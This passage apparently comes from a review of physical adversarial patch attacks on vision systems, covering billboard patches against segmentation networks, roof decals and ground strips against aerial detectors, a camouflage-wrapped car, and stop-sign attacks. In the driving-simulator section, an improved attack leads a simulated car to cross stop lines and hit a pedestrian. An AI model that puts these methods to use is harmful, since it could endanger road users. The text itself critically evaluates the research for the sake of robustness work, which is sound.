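For a more realistic test, Nesti and colleagues put billboards beside the road in CARLA, a driving simulator. Their "scene-specific" attack assumes that the attacker has chosen one billboard and can collect pictures of it from passing positions. Because the simulator knows exactly where the billboard and the camera are, the program can calculate where each corner of the patch will appear:

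$$p_{image} = K \; T_{world \to camera} \; T_{billboard \to world} \; p_{billboard}$$

The two *T* matrices rotate and shift a point from the billboard's coordinates to the camera's. Multiplying by *K*, which contains the focal length and the centre of the image, and dividing by the distance ahead gives a position in pixels. With an image 2,048 pixels wide and a 90-degree field of view, the focal length is 1,024 pixels. A corner 20 metres ahead and 5 metres to the right appears 256 pixels right of centre (1,024 × 5/20).

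Now suppose a billboard 7.5 metres wide stands parallel to the road, so that its far edge is 27.5 metres ahead. That edge appears 186 pixels right of centre, and the whole billboard is only 70 pixels wide in the image, compared with 384 pixels if it faced the camera from 20 metres away. Random shifts and changes of size can't reproduce this narrowing or make the far edge shorter than the near one. The scene-specific attack instead warps the patch correctly for each training picture.

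The patches were 150 by 300 pixels and measured 3.75 by 7.5 metres. With far fewer pixels, the optimiser had too few values to adjust. With far more, each patch pixel became smaller than an image pixel, and its detail was lost. The supplement suggests making patch pixels and image pixels about the same size, although this is possible only at one distance.

The researchers first retrained the networks on simulated images. To test a finished patch, they imported it into the simulator as a picture on the billboard and drove past again. The table lists mIoU at three billboards.

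| Network | Billboard | Random patch | Fixed position | With EOT | Scene-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICNet | 1 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| ICNet | 2 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| ICNet | 3 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| BiSeNet | 1 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| BiSeNet | 2 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| BiSeNet | 3 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| DDRNet | 1 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
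| DDRNet | 2 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| DDRNet | 3 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.59 |

The patches computed for a fixed position had been the strongest on Cityscapes, but they had almost no effect here. A ranking based on patches pasted into photographs can therefore reverse when the camera moves.

Nesti and colleagues write that the scene-specific attack beat EOT in almost all cases. But by mIoU, it won in four of nine cases, tied in four and lost in one, and only two of the wins were by more than one point. Using the scene's geometry clearly helped the attack on BiSeNet at the first billboard, but the general advantage is small.

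Even the best patches lowered mIoU by only 2 to 13 points compared with a random patch. This probably understates the damage somewhat, because mIoU is averaged over all the Cityscapes classes, including some that never appear in the simulated town and whose IoU is therefore zero with or without an attack.

*CARLA-GeAR* (2022), a tool from the same group, automates tests of this kind. It generates simulated driving datasets with patches on billboards or the back of a truck, so researchers can compare networks and defences on the same scenes. *Adversarial Manhole* (2024) moves the patch to the road surface and makes it resemble a manhole cover. It reports an attack success rate of 96% against segmentation in simulation, but the mislabelled area was only about as large as the patch.

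### The printed poster

For the outdoor test, Nesti and colleagues collected 1,000 images with a dashboard camera while driving through their city. The images had not been labelled by hand, so they used ICNet's predictions as the correct answers. They computed a patch with EOT, printed it as a 1 by 2 metre poster, and photographed it and a random poster of the same size from a car.

In the published pictures, the optimised poster changes the predicted labels over a noticeable area, while the random poster does not. Parts of the scene far from the optimised poster keep their labels, and the effect grows as the car approaches. No mIoU or success rate is reported, because without hand-drawn labels there was no accepted standard to score against. Counting the pixels whose predicted labels differed between the two posters would have measured the effect without hand-drawn labels.

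Nesti and colleagues conclude that the weak results in the simulator and outdoors raise doubts about the practical relevance of these attacks. But the poster had a fourteenth of the area of the simulated patch, so at the same distance it filled a fourteenth as much of the image. It also had no colour restriction and no scene-specific geometry, which they had not yet been able to implement outdoors. The test shows that a printed pattern can disturb one network at close range, but it can't separate the effects of size, ink and viewing angle. They mention several practical obstacles: large rigid prints are expensive, the weather changes, and a suitable street corner has to be free of traffic.

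Rossolini and colleagues repeated the evaluation with more kinds of attack, again using pasted, simulated and printed patches. They found that the patches often affected only the area around them.

### Transfer between segmentation networks

The effect of a segmentation patch seems to depend even more on the network it was made for than that of a detection patch. Shekhar and colleagues computed one 200 by 200 pixel patch for each of seven networks and tested every patch on all seven. SegFormer is a transformer, and the others are convolutional. The last column gives each network's lowest mIoU under a patch made for a different network.

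| Victim | Random patch | Its own patch | Best patch from another network |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIDNet-S | 86.52% | 77.91% | 86.29% |
| PIDNet-M | 86.19% | 73.16% | 86.13% |
| PIDNet-L | 89.96% | 79.14% | 89.82% |
| ICNet | 65.55% | 62.04% | 65.38% |
| BiSeNetV1 | 71.10% | 65.05% | 71.15% |
| BiSeNetV2 | 68.44% | 29.91% | 68.44% |
| SegFormer | 81.18% | 44.91% | 80.97% |

Transferred patches lowered the target network's score by at most a quarter of a point more than a random patch did. This was true even for transfers among the three PIDNets, which differ mainly in size.

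The earlier results mostly agree. In the simulator, Nesti and colleagues' results with transferred patches were within about a point of those with a random patch. On Cityscapes, they found more transfer to DDRNet, whose mIoU was 0.71 with a random patch, 0.62 with one made for ICNet and 0.59 with one made for DDRNet itself. But the ICNet patch barely changed the average share of each class's pixels that DDRNet labelled correctly, which fell from 0.80 to 0.79. Together, these results suggest that DDRNet mostly mislabelled a few pixels as small classes, perhaps on the patch itself.

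Shrestha and colleagues' decals are an exception, since they worked far better on DeepLabv3 than on SegFormer-B0, one of their two white-box targets. But DeepLabv3 missed most of the vehicles even without a decal, and an unoptimised decal of the same size hid 17% of the vehicles it found.

The patches in the 2025 study were also easier to compute than printed ones would be. EOT normally changes the patch as a camera would. Shekhar and colleagues scaled, cropped and flipped the street scene, then pasted the patch unaltered at the centre. They argue that an attack should work "in its standard form" whatever happens to the image, but a camera that sees the street from another angle also sees the patch from another angle. Their result is good evidence that patches computed this way do not transfer, but little evidence of how well any of them would work once printed.

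### Local and widespread damage

In the example pictures from the 2025 study, patches for convolutional networks mainly changed the labels of nearby pixels. One caused PIDNet-L to label part of the middle of the road as pavement. The patch for SegFormer affected a wider area, causing the network to label sky and trees at the left and top of the image as "building". Shekhar and colleagues attribute this wider effect to self-attention.

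That explanation is reasonable, but they tested only one transformer and did not measure distance. BiSeNetV2, a convolutional network, lost slightly more mIoU to its own patch than SegFormer did. SegFormer's patch also received about 45,000 updates during training, compared with about 15,000 for each of the others, because SegFormer is larger and fitted into memory only with one image at a time.

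Shekhar and colleagues tracked individual classes for the three PIDNets while computing the patches. Sky was almost unaffected, apart from a late drop for PIDNet-L, and vegetation lost little. Road and pavement lost much more on PIDNet-S and PIDNet-L than on PIDNet-M. They suggest that sky held up because it is a simple class, but its position may explain the result just as well. The patch was always at the centre of the picture, with the road just below it and the sky at the top, so a patch with a local effect would rarely reach the sky. Moving the patch upwards would test this.

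A larger comparison supports the contrast between transformers and convolutional networks. In *Benchmarking the spatial robustness of DNNs via natural and adversarial localized corruptions*, Marchiori Pietrosanti, Rossolini and colleagues (2026) evaluated 14 segmentation networks on Cityscapes. They measured accuracy separately inside and outside the altered area to show whether damage spreads. Transformers coped well with local noise, snow and similar faults but were highly vulnerable to local attacks, while convolutional networks showed the opposite pattern.

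The program adds a small change to part of one image, limited to 16 or 32 steps out of 255 in each colour value, and computes it afresh for every image, so these attacks are not printable patches. It also attacks the same area several times, each time targeting only the pixels whose labels it has not yet flipped, and counts a pixel as wrong if any attempt flipped its label. If one attempt flips 40% of the pixels and another flips 35%, half of them new, the combined figure is 57.5%, although neither pattern flips more than 40% on its own. This is a sensible way to look for weak points in a network, but it overstates what one attacker could do with one patch.

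PSPNet is a convolutional network, yet the 2022 patches ruined its output across the whole image. It pools information from the entire image before labelling each pixel, so a strong enough pattern can influence every label. How a network gathers information from distant parts of an image may affect its vulnerability more than whether it is a transformer or a convolutional network.

A network can also look robust because the attack on it went wrong. Shrestha and colleagues attacked two networks that differed only in their feature extractor, which was convolutional in one and a Swin transformer in the other. During optimisation of the decal for the Swin network, the loss rose instead of falling. The decal succeeded in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% for an unoptimised decal, and this could have been mistaken for evidence that Swin's kind of attention made the network immune. After they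 changed the loss and how the program represented the ink colours, the rate rose to 5.9%. The convolutional network was still easier to attack, at 16.2%. Most comparisons between architectures use one patch per network, so a failed optimisation could easily be mistaken for robustness.

### One image or many

Papers on segmentation attacks often include a picture in which a small patch corrupts the labels over a large area, but average results tend to show damage close to the patch. Shrestha and colleagues suggest that this is because a patch fitted to a single image can do far more damage than a universal one.

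The decals mostly removed vehicle pixels that they covered. Over the whole test set, the printable decal removed 11.1% of the vehicle's pixels under its footprint and 1.9% outside it. To find out whether the loss function was at fault, the researchers tried several alternatives, including one that counted only pixels outside the footprint. None increased the damage outside the footprint by more than about a tenth of a percentage point.

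They then kept the original loss but computed a separate patch for each view instead of one universal patch. They chose 24 evenly spaced views of two pickups from almost directly overhead, without looking at any attack results. Each patch had the same size and position on the vehicle as the universal one. The attacked model was SegFormer-B0.

| Patch | Attack success rate | Vehicle pixels removed under the patch | Vehicle pixels removed outside it |
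|---|---|---|---|
| Universal, printable | 41.7% | 25.2% | 3.0% |
| Universal, free pixels | 58.3% | 34.1% | 6.5% |
| One image, printable | 100% | 48.0% | 26.2% |
| One image, free pixels | 100% | 48.4% | 47.0% |

The drops in IoU suggest that both pixel columns are percentages of the whole vehicle. On that reading, the free-pixel patches fitted to one image removed about 95% of the vehicle from the segmentation, including nearly everything outside the decal. The universal free-pixel patch removed about 41%, most of it under the decal.

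Ordinary overfitting to the training vehicles does not explain the difference, because a universal free-pixel patch from a shorter run was weak even on its own training images. It removed 3.3% of vehicle pixels outside its footprint on those images and 2.2% on new ones.

A picture of widespread segmentation errors may show a patch that works only in that picture. Shrestha and colleagues call their one-image results an upper bound, not an attack, because they scored each patch on the frame used to compute it, and a car's camera never records the same frame twice. Comparing a dramatic example with a universal patch requires knowing whether the example's patch was made for that image.

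However, Shrestha and colleagues changed several things at once. Their universal patch had to work on different vehicles, altitudes and positions, while each one-image patch only had to work on one vehicle from one viewpoint. Nesti and colleagues' results help to separate these factors. Their fixed-position patches had to work on many photographs but always appeared at the same place and size, and they were much stronger than the patches with EOT, especially the larger one for DDRNet. Much of what Shrestha and colleagues attribute to universality may therefore come from changes in position and size, and less from the number of scenes.

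The two results for SegFormer are consistent with this interpretation. Shekhar and colleagues' patch was universal across photographs but fixed at the centre, and it affected areas far from the patch in scenes that weren't used to compute it. Shrestha and colleagues' universal decals moved and changed size with the vehicle, and the damage stayed close to them. The studies also used different losses and very different patch sizes. A 2-metre decal at the typical resolution covers about 0.14% of the frame, while Shekhar and colleagues' patch covers 1.9%.

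PSPNet is harder to reconcile with this explanation. Its patch had to work on hundreds of unseen photographs, with random changes in position and size, and it still destroyed the labels everywhere. Universality limits the damage on some networks but doesn't guarantee that it stays local. The evidence from Shrestha and colleagues is also limited to one network and two vehicles, and it covers damage only within a few metres of the decal because their loss ignored everything except the vehicle. A clearer test would increase the number of training images while keeping the patch in one place, then vary the patch's position and size on a single image, and repeat both experiments on networks that use distant context differently.

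## Outdoor trials on vehicles, seen from the road and from the air

A car is rigid, so a print on it doesn't wrinkle as it would on a T-shirt, but the camera may be much farther away. Most distances measured in the clothing trials were under 5 metres. In overhead trials, cameras have filmed cars from 40 to about 120 metres, where the whole patch may be only a few dozen pixels wide.

### What distance does to a patch

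A higher camera averages away coarser detail in the patch, because each image pixel covers a greater width of ground, *g*. The number of patch pixels across one image pixel, ρ = *Rg*/*s*, therefore grows in proportion to the camera's height. For the 2-metre roof decal that Shrestha and colleagues tested, ρ is 7.2 from about 40 metres up and 10.8 from 60 metres.

The table shows how often the decal hid a vehicle from SegFormer-B0, a segmentation network, in simulated views from almost directly overhead. The two middle columns follow from the formula and the camera's focal length. Each row covers 55 to 68 views.

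| Camera height | Patch pixels per image pixel | Width of the decal in the image | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19–30 m | 3.4–5.4 | 75–47 pixels | 69.1% |
| 30–40 m | 5.4–7.2 | 47–36 pixels | 18.2% |
| 40–50 m | 7.2–9.0 | 36–28 pixels | 6.7% |
| 50–63 m | 9.0–11.3 | 28–23 pixels | 3.6% |

An unoptimised decal of the same size hid almost nothing at any height, so the effect lost must be that of the computed pattern. Averaging probably isn't the only cause, because the program had already blurred away detail that the camera could not resolve from 40 metres during the optimisation. The remaining detail should have been visible from any lower height, yet success had already fallen to 18% between 30 and 40 metres. The network also gets fewer pixels of the vehicle from higher up, and one decal has to work at every height.

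Success also fell with viewing angle, from 29% within 10 degrees of vertical to zero beyond 60 degrees, where a flat roof appears less than half as long as it does from above. Some decline was to be expected because the program had computed the decal using only views within 8 degrees of vertical.

### What an ordinary decal does

The decal was much less effective on detectors. RetinaNet missed 5.1% of the vehicles it had found without a decal. It missed 3.4% when an ordinary cargo marking of the same size replaced the decal, so the marking accounts for 67% of the attack's apparent success. The share was 84% on YOLOv8n, 88% on FCOS and 41% on Faster R-CNN. Shrestha and colleagues give the range as one half to nine tenths, but the Faster R-CNN figure is below that.

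The control sometimes accounts for a smaller share of the success. Liu and colleagues pasted patches onto overhead pictures of ships and found that random-noise patches succeeded 7% to 11% of the time and optimised patches 49% to 58%. Covering part of the ship therefore accounted for only 13% to 21% of the success. A control matters most when the attack is weak, because a few missed vehicles can then make up most of the result.

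An unoptimised decal can help a network find a vehicle. SegFormer-B0 missed much of the plain body of a box truck, and adding an unoptimised decal to the roof improved the overlap between its output and the true outline (IoU) in 98% of views. A grey square did so in 96%. The optimised decal also raised the average IoU, but by 0.128 compared with 0.153 for the unoptimised one, so its pattern offset only part of the benefit of having something on the roof.

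### Printed decals on model cars

For a physical test, Shrestha and colleagues printed the decal at a small scale and put it on two die-cast model vehicles. The length of a vehicle in the image, in pixels, is

$$L_{px} = \frac{fL}{d}$$

where *L* is its real length, *d* its distance and *f* the focal length in pixels. Shrinking the vehicle and the distance by the same factor leaves the result unchanged. For example, a 5-metre truck 40 metres away looks as long as a 10-centimetre model 80 centimetres away. The model does not reproduce full-size paintwork, the air between a drone and the ground, or the drone's movement.

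The researchers took 24 pairs of photographs of the models, with and without the decal, keeping the camera in the same position for each pair. They had planned to use printed markers to calculate the camera's distance, but they assembled the marker frame incorrectly and had to use the known length of each model instead. In 21 pairs, the distance corresponded to a height within the simulated range. The detector found the vehicle in both pictures of all 21 pairs.

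The true success rate could still be above zero. If it is *p*, the chance of 21 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)²¹, which falls to 5% when *p* is 0.133. The test therefore makes rates above 0.133 unlikely, but it can't exclude the simulated rate of 0.121 for views from nearly overhead, which would produce 21 straight failures about 7% of the time.

The 21 pairs are weaker evidence than 21 independent trials would be, because they came from only seven poses of the two models. If each pose counts once, the same calculation gives an upper bound of 0.35. Shrestha and colleagues don't say which network the 0.121 is for. Their pictures of the models show detections by RetinaNet, whose simulated rate over the whole test set was only 0.051. At that rate, there would be a one in three chance of 21 failures even if printing did no harm.

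The decal succeeded once, lowering the detector's score from 0.570 to 0.356. The researchers left that pair of pictures out of the calculation because its distance corresponded to a height below the simulated range. The success is consistent with the simulations, in which the decal worked better from low heights, but it is only one picture. The researchers could not test segmentation because the network outlined the undecorated models well enough in only 5 of the 24 photographs.

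### Paper on and around full-size cars

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, applied the 2019 method to real cars. They retrained YOLOv3 on overhead pictures and computed the patches with full access to its weights. One design was a 1.19 by 0.84 metre sheet for the roof. The other was three paper strips, each 3.2 metres long and 20 centimetres wide, laid on the ground around three sides of the car. An attacker could drive in between them without altering the car.

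The trials were filmed on a side street, from the tenth floor of a building about 40 metres up, and in a car park, from a drone at 60 metres. The patches for each place were computed from earlier pictures of it, which made the task easier than designing patches that hide a car anywhere.

They used one measure for the pasted tests and another for the printed ones. The average objectness reduction rate (AORR) compares each car's objectness score *s* before the patch is pasted with its score *s̃* afterwards. The objectness score ratio (OSR) compares the average scores for one car in two separate sets of video frames:

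$$\text{AORR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{s_i-\tilde{s}_i}{s_i}, \qquad \text{OSR} = \frac{\text{average score with the printed patch}}{\text{average score without it}}$$

A stronger attack has a higher AORR and a lower OSR, but one minus the OSR does not equal the AORR. If one score falls from 0.9 to 0.3 and another from 0.6 to 0.5, the reductions are 67% and 17%, and their average, the AORR, is 42%. The average score falls from 0.75 to 0.4, so the OSR is 0.53, a reduction of 47%. Neither measure counts missed cars. A score that falls from 0.99 to 0.51 has almost halved, but a detector with a threshold of 0.5 still reports the car.

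| Place and patch | AORR, random pattern pasted | AORR, optimised patch pasted | OSR, optimised patch printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side street, roof | 29.0% | 71.2% | 0.20 to 0.34 |
| Side street, around the car | 22.0% | 81.4% | 0.43 and 0.75 |
| Car park, roof | 51.3% | 87.8% | 0.21, 0.51 and 0.75 |

The strips did better than the roof patch when pasted digitally but worse when printed. With cars parked in the sun, the OSR was 0.25 with the roof patch and 0.43 with the strips for a grey car, and 0.29 and 0.75 for a white car. The strips may be more sensitive to placement, because the detector has to combine the car with a pattern beside it, whereas a roof patch moves with the car.

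Du and colleagues printed only optimised patches, so the pasted random patterns are the closest thing to a control. On the side street, the printed roof patches lowered the average score by 66% to 80%, compared with 29% for a pasted random pattern. This is fairly good evidence that a printed pattern can affect a detector from 40 metres. In the car park, the printed patches lowered the scores for the grey and white cars by 49% and 25%, no more than the 51% for a random pattern, so they may have done little more than cover the roof. The score for a blue car fell by 79%, but the car was in the shade and the detector had been less confident about it to begin with.

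The side-street trial has 4,699 frames with patches but only two cars, and the car-park trial has three.

#### The 2026 version of the test

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, compared the same two designs and a third with strips along only the left and right sides of the car. When they pasted the patches digitally into side-street images, AORR was 85.51% for the three strips, 72.59% for the roof patch and 67.43% for the two strips. They report that the roof patch was more robust once printed, with an OSR of 0.197 to 0.343, but that range excludes the car park, where OSR reached 0.746.

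Woo and Lee don't seem to have run a second printed trial, although they describe the filming as their own. All eleven printed results and both frame totals match those from 2021, and the caption of the results table cites Du and colleagues. The agreement between the two papers therefore adds no independent evidence about printed patches.

In the new pasted results, the random pattern's share of the effect depends heavily on the measure. Mean average precision was 56.22% for the clean pictures, 20.01% with a random pattern on the roof and 5.98% with the optimised one. The random pattern caused 72% of the total fall in precision, but only 40% of the total reduction in objectness. For the three strips, the shares were 59% and 24%. Woo and Lee attribute the fall in precision mainly to the optimised patterns, but in their figures the random patterns account for most of it in both designs.

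The choice of measure also affects their conclusion about weather. Both studies found that simulating rain, fog, snow and changes of light while computing the patches lowered AORR, which means a weaker attack. But in Woo and Lee's test it also lowered mean average precision, from 5.98% to 4.10% for the roof patch, which means a slightly stronger one. An attacker who wants the detector to miss cars would care more about mean average precision than about the average objectness score.

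The test of the smoothness (total variation) loss fits the distance formula. AORR for the three strips was 33% without this loss, 81% with a weight of 1, and 47% with a weight of 40, which produced a nearly uniform colour. The software shrank each picture to 256 by 256 pixels before detection, which removes fine detail much as distance does.

Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual adversarial attack against aerial detection in the physical world*, also put the pattern around the target instead of on it, because the detectors' attention maps suggested that the surroundings matter. They report that the attacks were strong in real scenes and transferred well between detectors. The weaker printed results for the strips in 2021 may therefore be due more to the strips' design than to the idea of placing a pattern around the target.

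### A Jeep filmed from 400 feet

Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues tested patches under harder conditions in the California desert for *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022). A drone followed a Jeep and recorded 22 videos, mostly from 400 feet (about 120 metres). The researchers fixed prints 4 feet (1.2 metres) square to the Jeep and laid others beside its route. The sun caused glare, and the Jeep threw up dust and passed behind trees.

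They attacked four versions of Faster R-CNN with Lee and Kolter's method, which raises the detector's whole training loss. When pasted into images, the patches mostly caused false detections on the patch itself, and some also hid nearby objects. The researchers looked for both effects in the videos and found no frame in which a patch worked, including in footage of the drone descending towards the Jeep.

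Several checks help explain the failure. The printed patches caused many false detections in close-up phone pictures, so printing had not destroyed the pattern, but they caused none in a phone picture of the whole Jeep with several patches attached. Patches pasted into the desert footage worked, but the researchers may have pasted them at their original width of 160 or 320 pixels, which would have made them much larger in the image than the prints.

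Size is the most likely cause. One set of patches came from satellite images in which each pixel covered 30 centimetres of ground, so a patch 160 pixels wide represented a square 48 metres across. The print was about one-fortieth as wide. From 400 feet, a 1080p camera with the 84-degree field of view from Shrestha's simulation would record a 4-foot print as only about 11 pixels wide. In a test with patches pasted into images, shrinking a patch to 89.5% of its size removed its effect.

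An attacker would normally prepare for this with expectation over transformation, which applies random changes to the patch during optimisation, but seven of the eight patches had no such changes. The eighth varied only in size, from half to twice the original, which was far too small a range to cover the difference. Hartnett and colleagues report that this variation did not help.

The patches also hid vehicles poorly when pasted into images. On the version of the detector trained with drone photographs, the smaller patch lowered mean average precision from 0.71 to 0.14, but mean average recall fell only from 0.77 to 0.74. The detector still found nearly as many vehicles as before but added many false detections, so there was little reason to expect a printed copy to hide the Jeep.

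The trial by Hartnett and colleagues shows that patches computed at one size fail at a very different size, and that an attacker who downloads a standard attack and prints the result may not fool the detector. They also conclude that adversarial examples are not a serious threat to overhead detectors, at least with current models and methods. That goes beyond this evidence, because the trial didn't test a patch designed to hide a vehicle from 400 feet.

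### A whole car wrapped in film

A flat patch on the roof is barely visible from the road. Full-coverage camouflage covers the entire body, so part of the pattern faces the camera from any direction, but most physical tests have used scale models because wrapping a car is expensive. For *Does Adversarial Camouflage Really Work on Real Objects?*, a March 2026 preprint, Di, Cai and colleagues wrapped a real Peugeot 307 in matte plastic film. They believe this is the first quantitative test of full-coverage camouflage on a real car.

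The pattern came from earlier work on a different car model, so they first had to fit it to the Peugeot. They matched parts such as the doors and bonnet and moved each point of the texture by

$$u_t = D\,S\,u_s + t$$

Here *u<sub>s</sub>* is a point's position on the original texture and *u<sub>t</sub>* is its position on the new one. *D* corrects the direction, *S* stretches or shrinks the part, and *t* shifts it. Suppose a door runs from 0.2 to 0.4 across the original texture and from 0.5 to 0.8 across the new one. If the direction is unchanged, stretching by 1.5 and then shifting by 0.2 moves a point at 0.3 to 0.65. The researchers then adjusted the proportions of each part and blended the colours where the parts met.

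The earlier scale models were about one twenty-fourth the size of a real car, and simply enlarging the pattern would have blurred it, so the researchers used a super-resolution network to add sharper detail before printing. The detail such a network adds looks plausible but is not computed to fool a detector, and a distant camera would average much of it away anyway. The researchers used the non-printability score only to check the finished design, and corrected colours where necessary.

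Di and colleagues parked the car facing north, south, east and west in turn. Each time, they photographed it from all sides at two distances and from a roof about two storeys up, then ran several common detectors on the pictures. The camouflage had a measurable effect on the real car, but a much smaller one than in simulation. They attribute the difference to losses in transferring the texture, the outdoor conditions and the robustness of the detectors.

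The first of these causes is partly a result of the experiment's design. A pattern computed for the Peugeot's own shape might have done better, since stretching a pattern and filling in its detail can both weaken it. But an attacker with a limited budget would face the same problem when using a published pattern made for another car. All the photographs are also of one print on one car, so taking more of them could not show how much the result would vary with another wrap.

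### A real gap or too few photographs

Printed patches may be much weaker than digitally pasted ones when the camera is far away. Shrestha and colleagues find this more plausible because the results of Hartnett and colleagues and of Woo and Lee also suggest it. But Woo and Lee's results for printed patches apparently come from Du and colleagues, who present them as evidence that printed patches work. The desert trial does show a gap, and the printed patches failed in all 22 videos, so the failure wasn't bad luck. The trial can't show how much of that gap a better-designed patch would close.

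The car wrap is better evidence of a general loss, and so is the reversal between the roof patches and the strips in 2021, although the latter is based on two cars. The printed roof patches on the side street are evidence that printing doesn't remove the effect entirely. Together, these trials make some loss likely, but they aren't enough to estimate its size. The trial with model cars adds almost no evidence, because its results would probably have been much the same with or without a loss.

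Shrestha and colleagues estimate that about 100 usable pairs from a fixed camera position would be enough to distinguish a success rate of 0.121 from zero. At that rate, about 12 pairs should succeed. If none did, the upper bound on the success rate would fall to about 0.03.

If a detector sometimes misses a car with an ordinary decal, its miss rate with an adversarial decal should be compared with that control rate, not with zero. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a rate of 12.1% and a control rate of 3.4% at the usual 5% significance level, a study would need about 145 independent photographs with each decal. If the true rate with the adversarial decal is only 5.1%, as for RetinaNet in simulation, it would need about 2,200 with each. For the photographs to be independent, the study would need many vehicles and places.

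The trial would also need a digital test on the same scenes. The researchers could photograph each vehicle bare, with the optimised print, and with an ordinary print of the same size, then digitally paste the optimised patch into the bare photograph at the print's size and position. Comparing the pasted and printed results would directly measure the gap between digital and physical performance, because the car, light and camera would be the same in both.

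## Commercial systems and public demonstrations

Most of the detectors in the trials so far were networks that researchers could download and run in isolation. In a commercial car or security camera, other software decides what to do with the detector's output, and the maker seldom explains how. An attacker usually doesn't know which network the product runs, so the patch has to transfer from the network it was designed on to an unknown one. The attacker doesn't know the confidence threshold either. A patch that lowers a person's score from 0.9 to 0.3 hides them at a threshold of 0.4, but not at 0.2.

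A product may also combine several sensors. RAND, a US research organisation, says this can lower the risk from adversarial attacks. For example, a patch on a pedestrian's shirt doesn't stop a laser scanner from measuring a solid object in the road.

Software that processes video often tracks objects as well as detecting them. A typical tracker starts following an object after a few consecutive detections and drops it only after a set number of consecutive misses. Suppose a patch hides a stop sign in 80% of frames, independently in each. The chance that the detector misses the sign in six given consecutive frames is 26%, but for 40 frames it is about 0.01%. The same patch could therefore defeat a tracker that drops objects after six misses and be almost useless against one that drops them after 40.

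### Missed stop signs in a simulated car

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested whether hiding a stop sign from a detector would make an automated car drive over the stop line. They printed signs from three published attacks, including the Eykholt group's attack on YOLOv2, and filmed them from the driving lane at 4 to 45 metres. They measured how often each detector missed the signs in each of nine distance ranges. In a driving simulator, they deleted the sign from the detector's output at those rates and passed the result to a tracker, a planner and a speed controller.

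The simulated car stopped in every run at 25, 30 and 35 mph, although the attack on YOLOv2 had a success rate of 71.2%. Wang and colleagues explain that the tracker had always started tracking the sign before the car came within its minimum braking distance of it, *v*²/2*a* for speed *v* and deceleration *a*. With a deceleration of 6 m/s², this distance is about 10 metres at 25 mph and 20 metres at 35 mph.

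The 71.2% figure was misleading. The table shows how often YOLOv2 detected the sign, and the last column is for an improved attack the team designed later.

| Distance | Clean sign | Original attack | Improved attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58.2% | 63.9% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% | 34.2% |
| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% | 12.0% |
| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% | 0% |
| 20–45 m | 0% | 0.1% or less | 0% |

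The success rate is the average share of misses over all nine ranges, and YOLOv2 never detected even the clean sign in the five farthest ranges. A clean sign has a "success rate" of 66.4% by the same calculation, so the attack added only about 5 points. Between 10 and 20 metres, YOLOv2 detected the altered sign slightly more often than the clean one, so the car would probably have stopped even without a tracker.

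The absence of violations also depended on the simulated car's settings. With gentler braking at 3.4 m/s² and two trackers that dropped objects after five or six missed frames, one of the original attacks on YOLOv5 caused violations at 35 mph in 50% of runs with one tracker and 20% with the other. Braking this gently from that speed takes about 36 metres, and the attack hid the sign in nearly every frame beyond 30 metres. The simulator also deleted detections independently in each frame, whereas misses in real video tend to be consecutive. Because trackers drop a sign after several consecutive misses, the simulation may understate the attacks' effect.

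To improve the attacks, Wang and colleagues changed the sign sizes used in expectation over transformation. As in the trial with model cars, a sign of width *L* at distance *D* appears *s* = *fL*/*D* pixels wide. If the car approaches at constant speed *v* and the camera records η frames per second, the number of frames *F* recorded for each pixel of growth is

$$\frac{dF}{ds} = \frac{\eta L f}{v s^2}$$

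The camera therefore records four times as many frames per pixel of growth when the sign is 40 pixels wide as when it is 80. Earlier attacks sampled all sign sizes equally. The new version sampled sizes in proportion to how often the camera records them, and only at distances between the minimum braking distance and the farthest distance at which the detector could find the sign.

The car then crossed the line in every run with YOLOv2 at 25 mph. With YOLOv3, it crossed in 40% of runs at 25 mph and 100% at 30 mph. With YOLOv5, the rates were 10%, 80% and 100% at the three speeds, and the 10% rate required an added total variation loss. All of these attacks were white-box.

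The result for published stop-sign attacks doesn't extend to people. The team digitally added the pattern from Xu's T-shirt to footage of a pedestrian. The simulated car hit the pedestrian in 47% of runs on average, or 82% with the improved method. There is no collision rate for a plain shirt, so it is unclear how many of these collisions the pattern caused.

### Sign recognition in cars on sale

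*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system, using altered speed-limit signs. Later studies tried other attacks on commercial cars, but each tested only one model. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the US. The paper identifies the cars only as C1 to C4.

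The researchers recreated three published attacks that hide signs: one by Eykholt's group, one from *Seeing isn't Believing*, and a 2022 attack that had reportedly worked on a commercial car. They computed each attack against YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN for a stop sign and a 25 mph speed-limit sign, producing six patterns per sign. They then drove each car three times past every pattern for the signs it could recognise, at 5 mph on the roof of a car park in bright sunlight. An attack succeeded if the dashboard did not show the sign when the driver needed it.

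| Car | Sign | Patterns that hid it | Remembered a sign removed 60 seconds earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop | 0 of 6 | No |
| C2 | Stop | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| C2 | Speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C3 | Speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C4 | Speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |

Only two of the 30 combinations (6.67%) worked, compared with an average transfer rate of 51.6% in the original papers. Published rates poorly predicted which attacks would work. The 2022 attack had the highest published rate, 89.8%, but failed on every car. The attack by Eykholt's group had the lowest, 18.9%, but hid the stop sign from C2 in all three runs when computed against Faster R-CNN.

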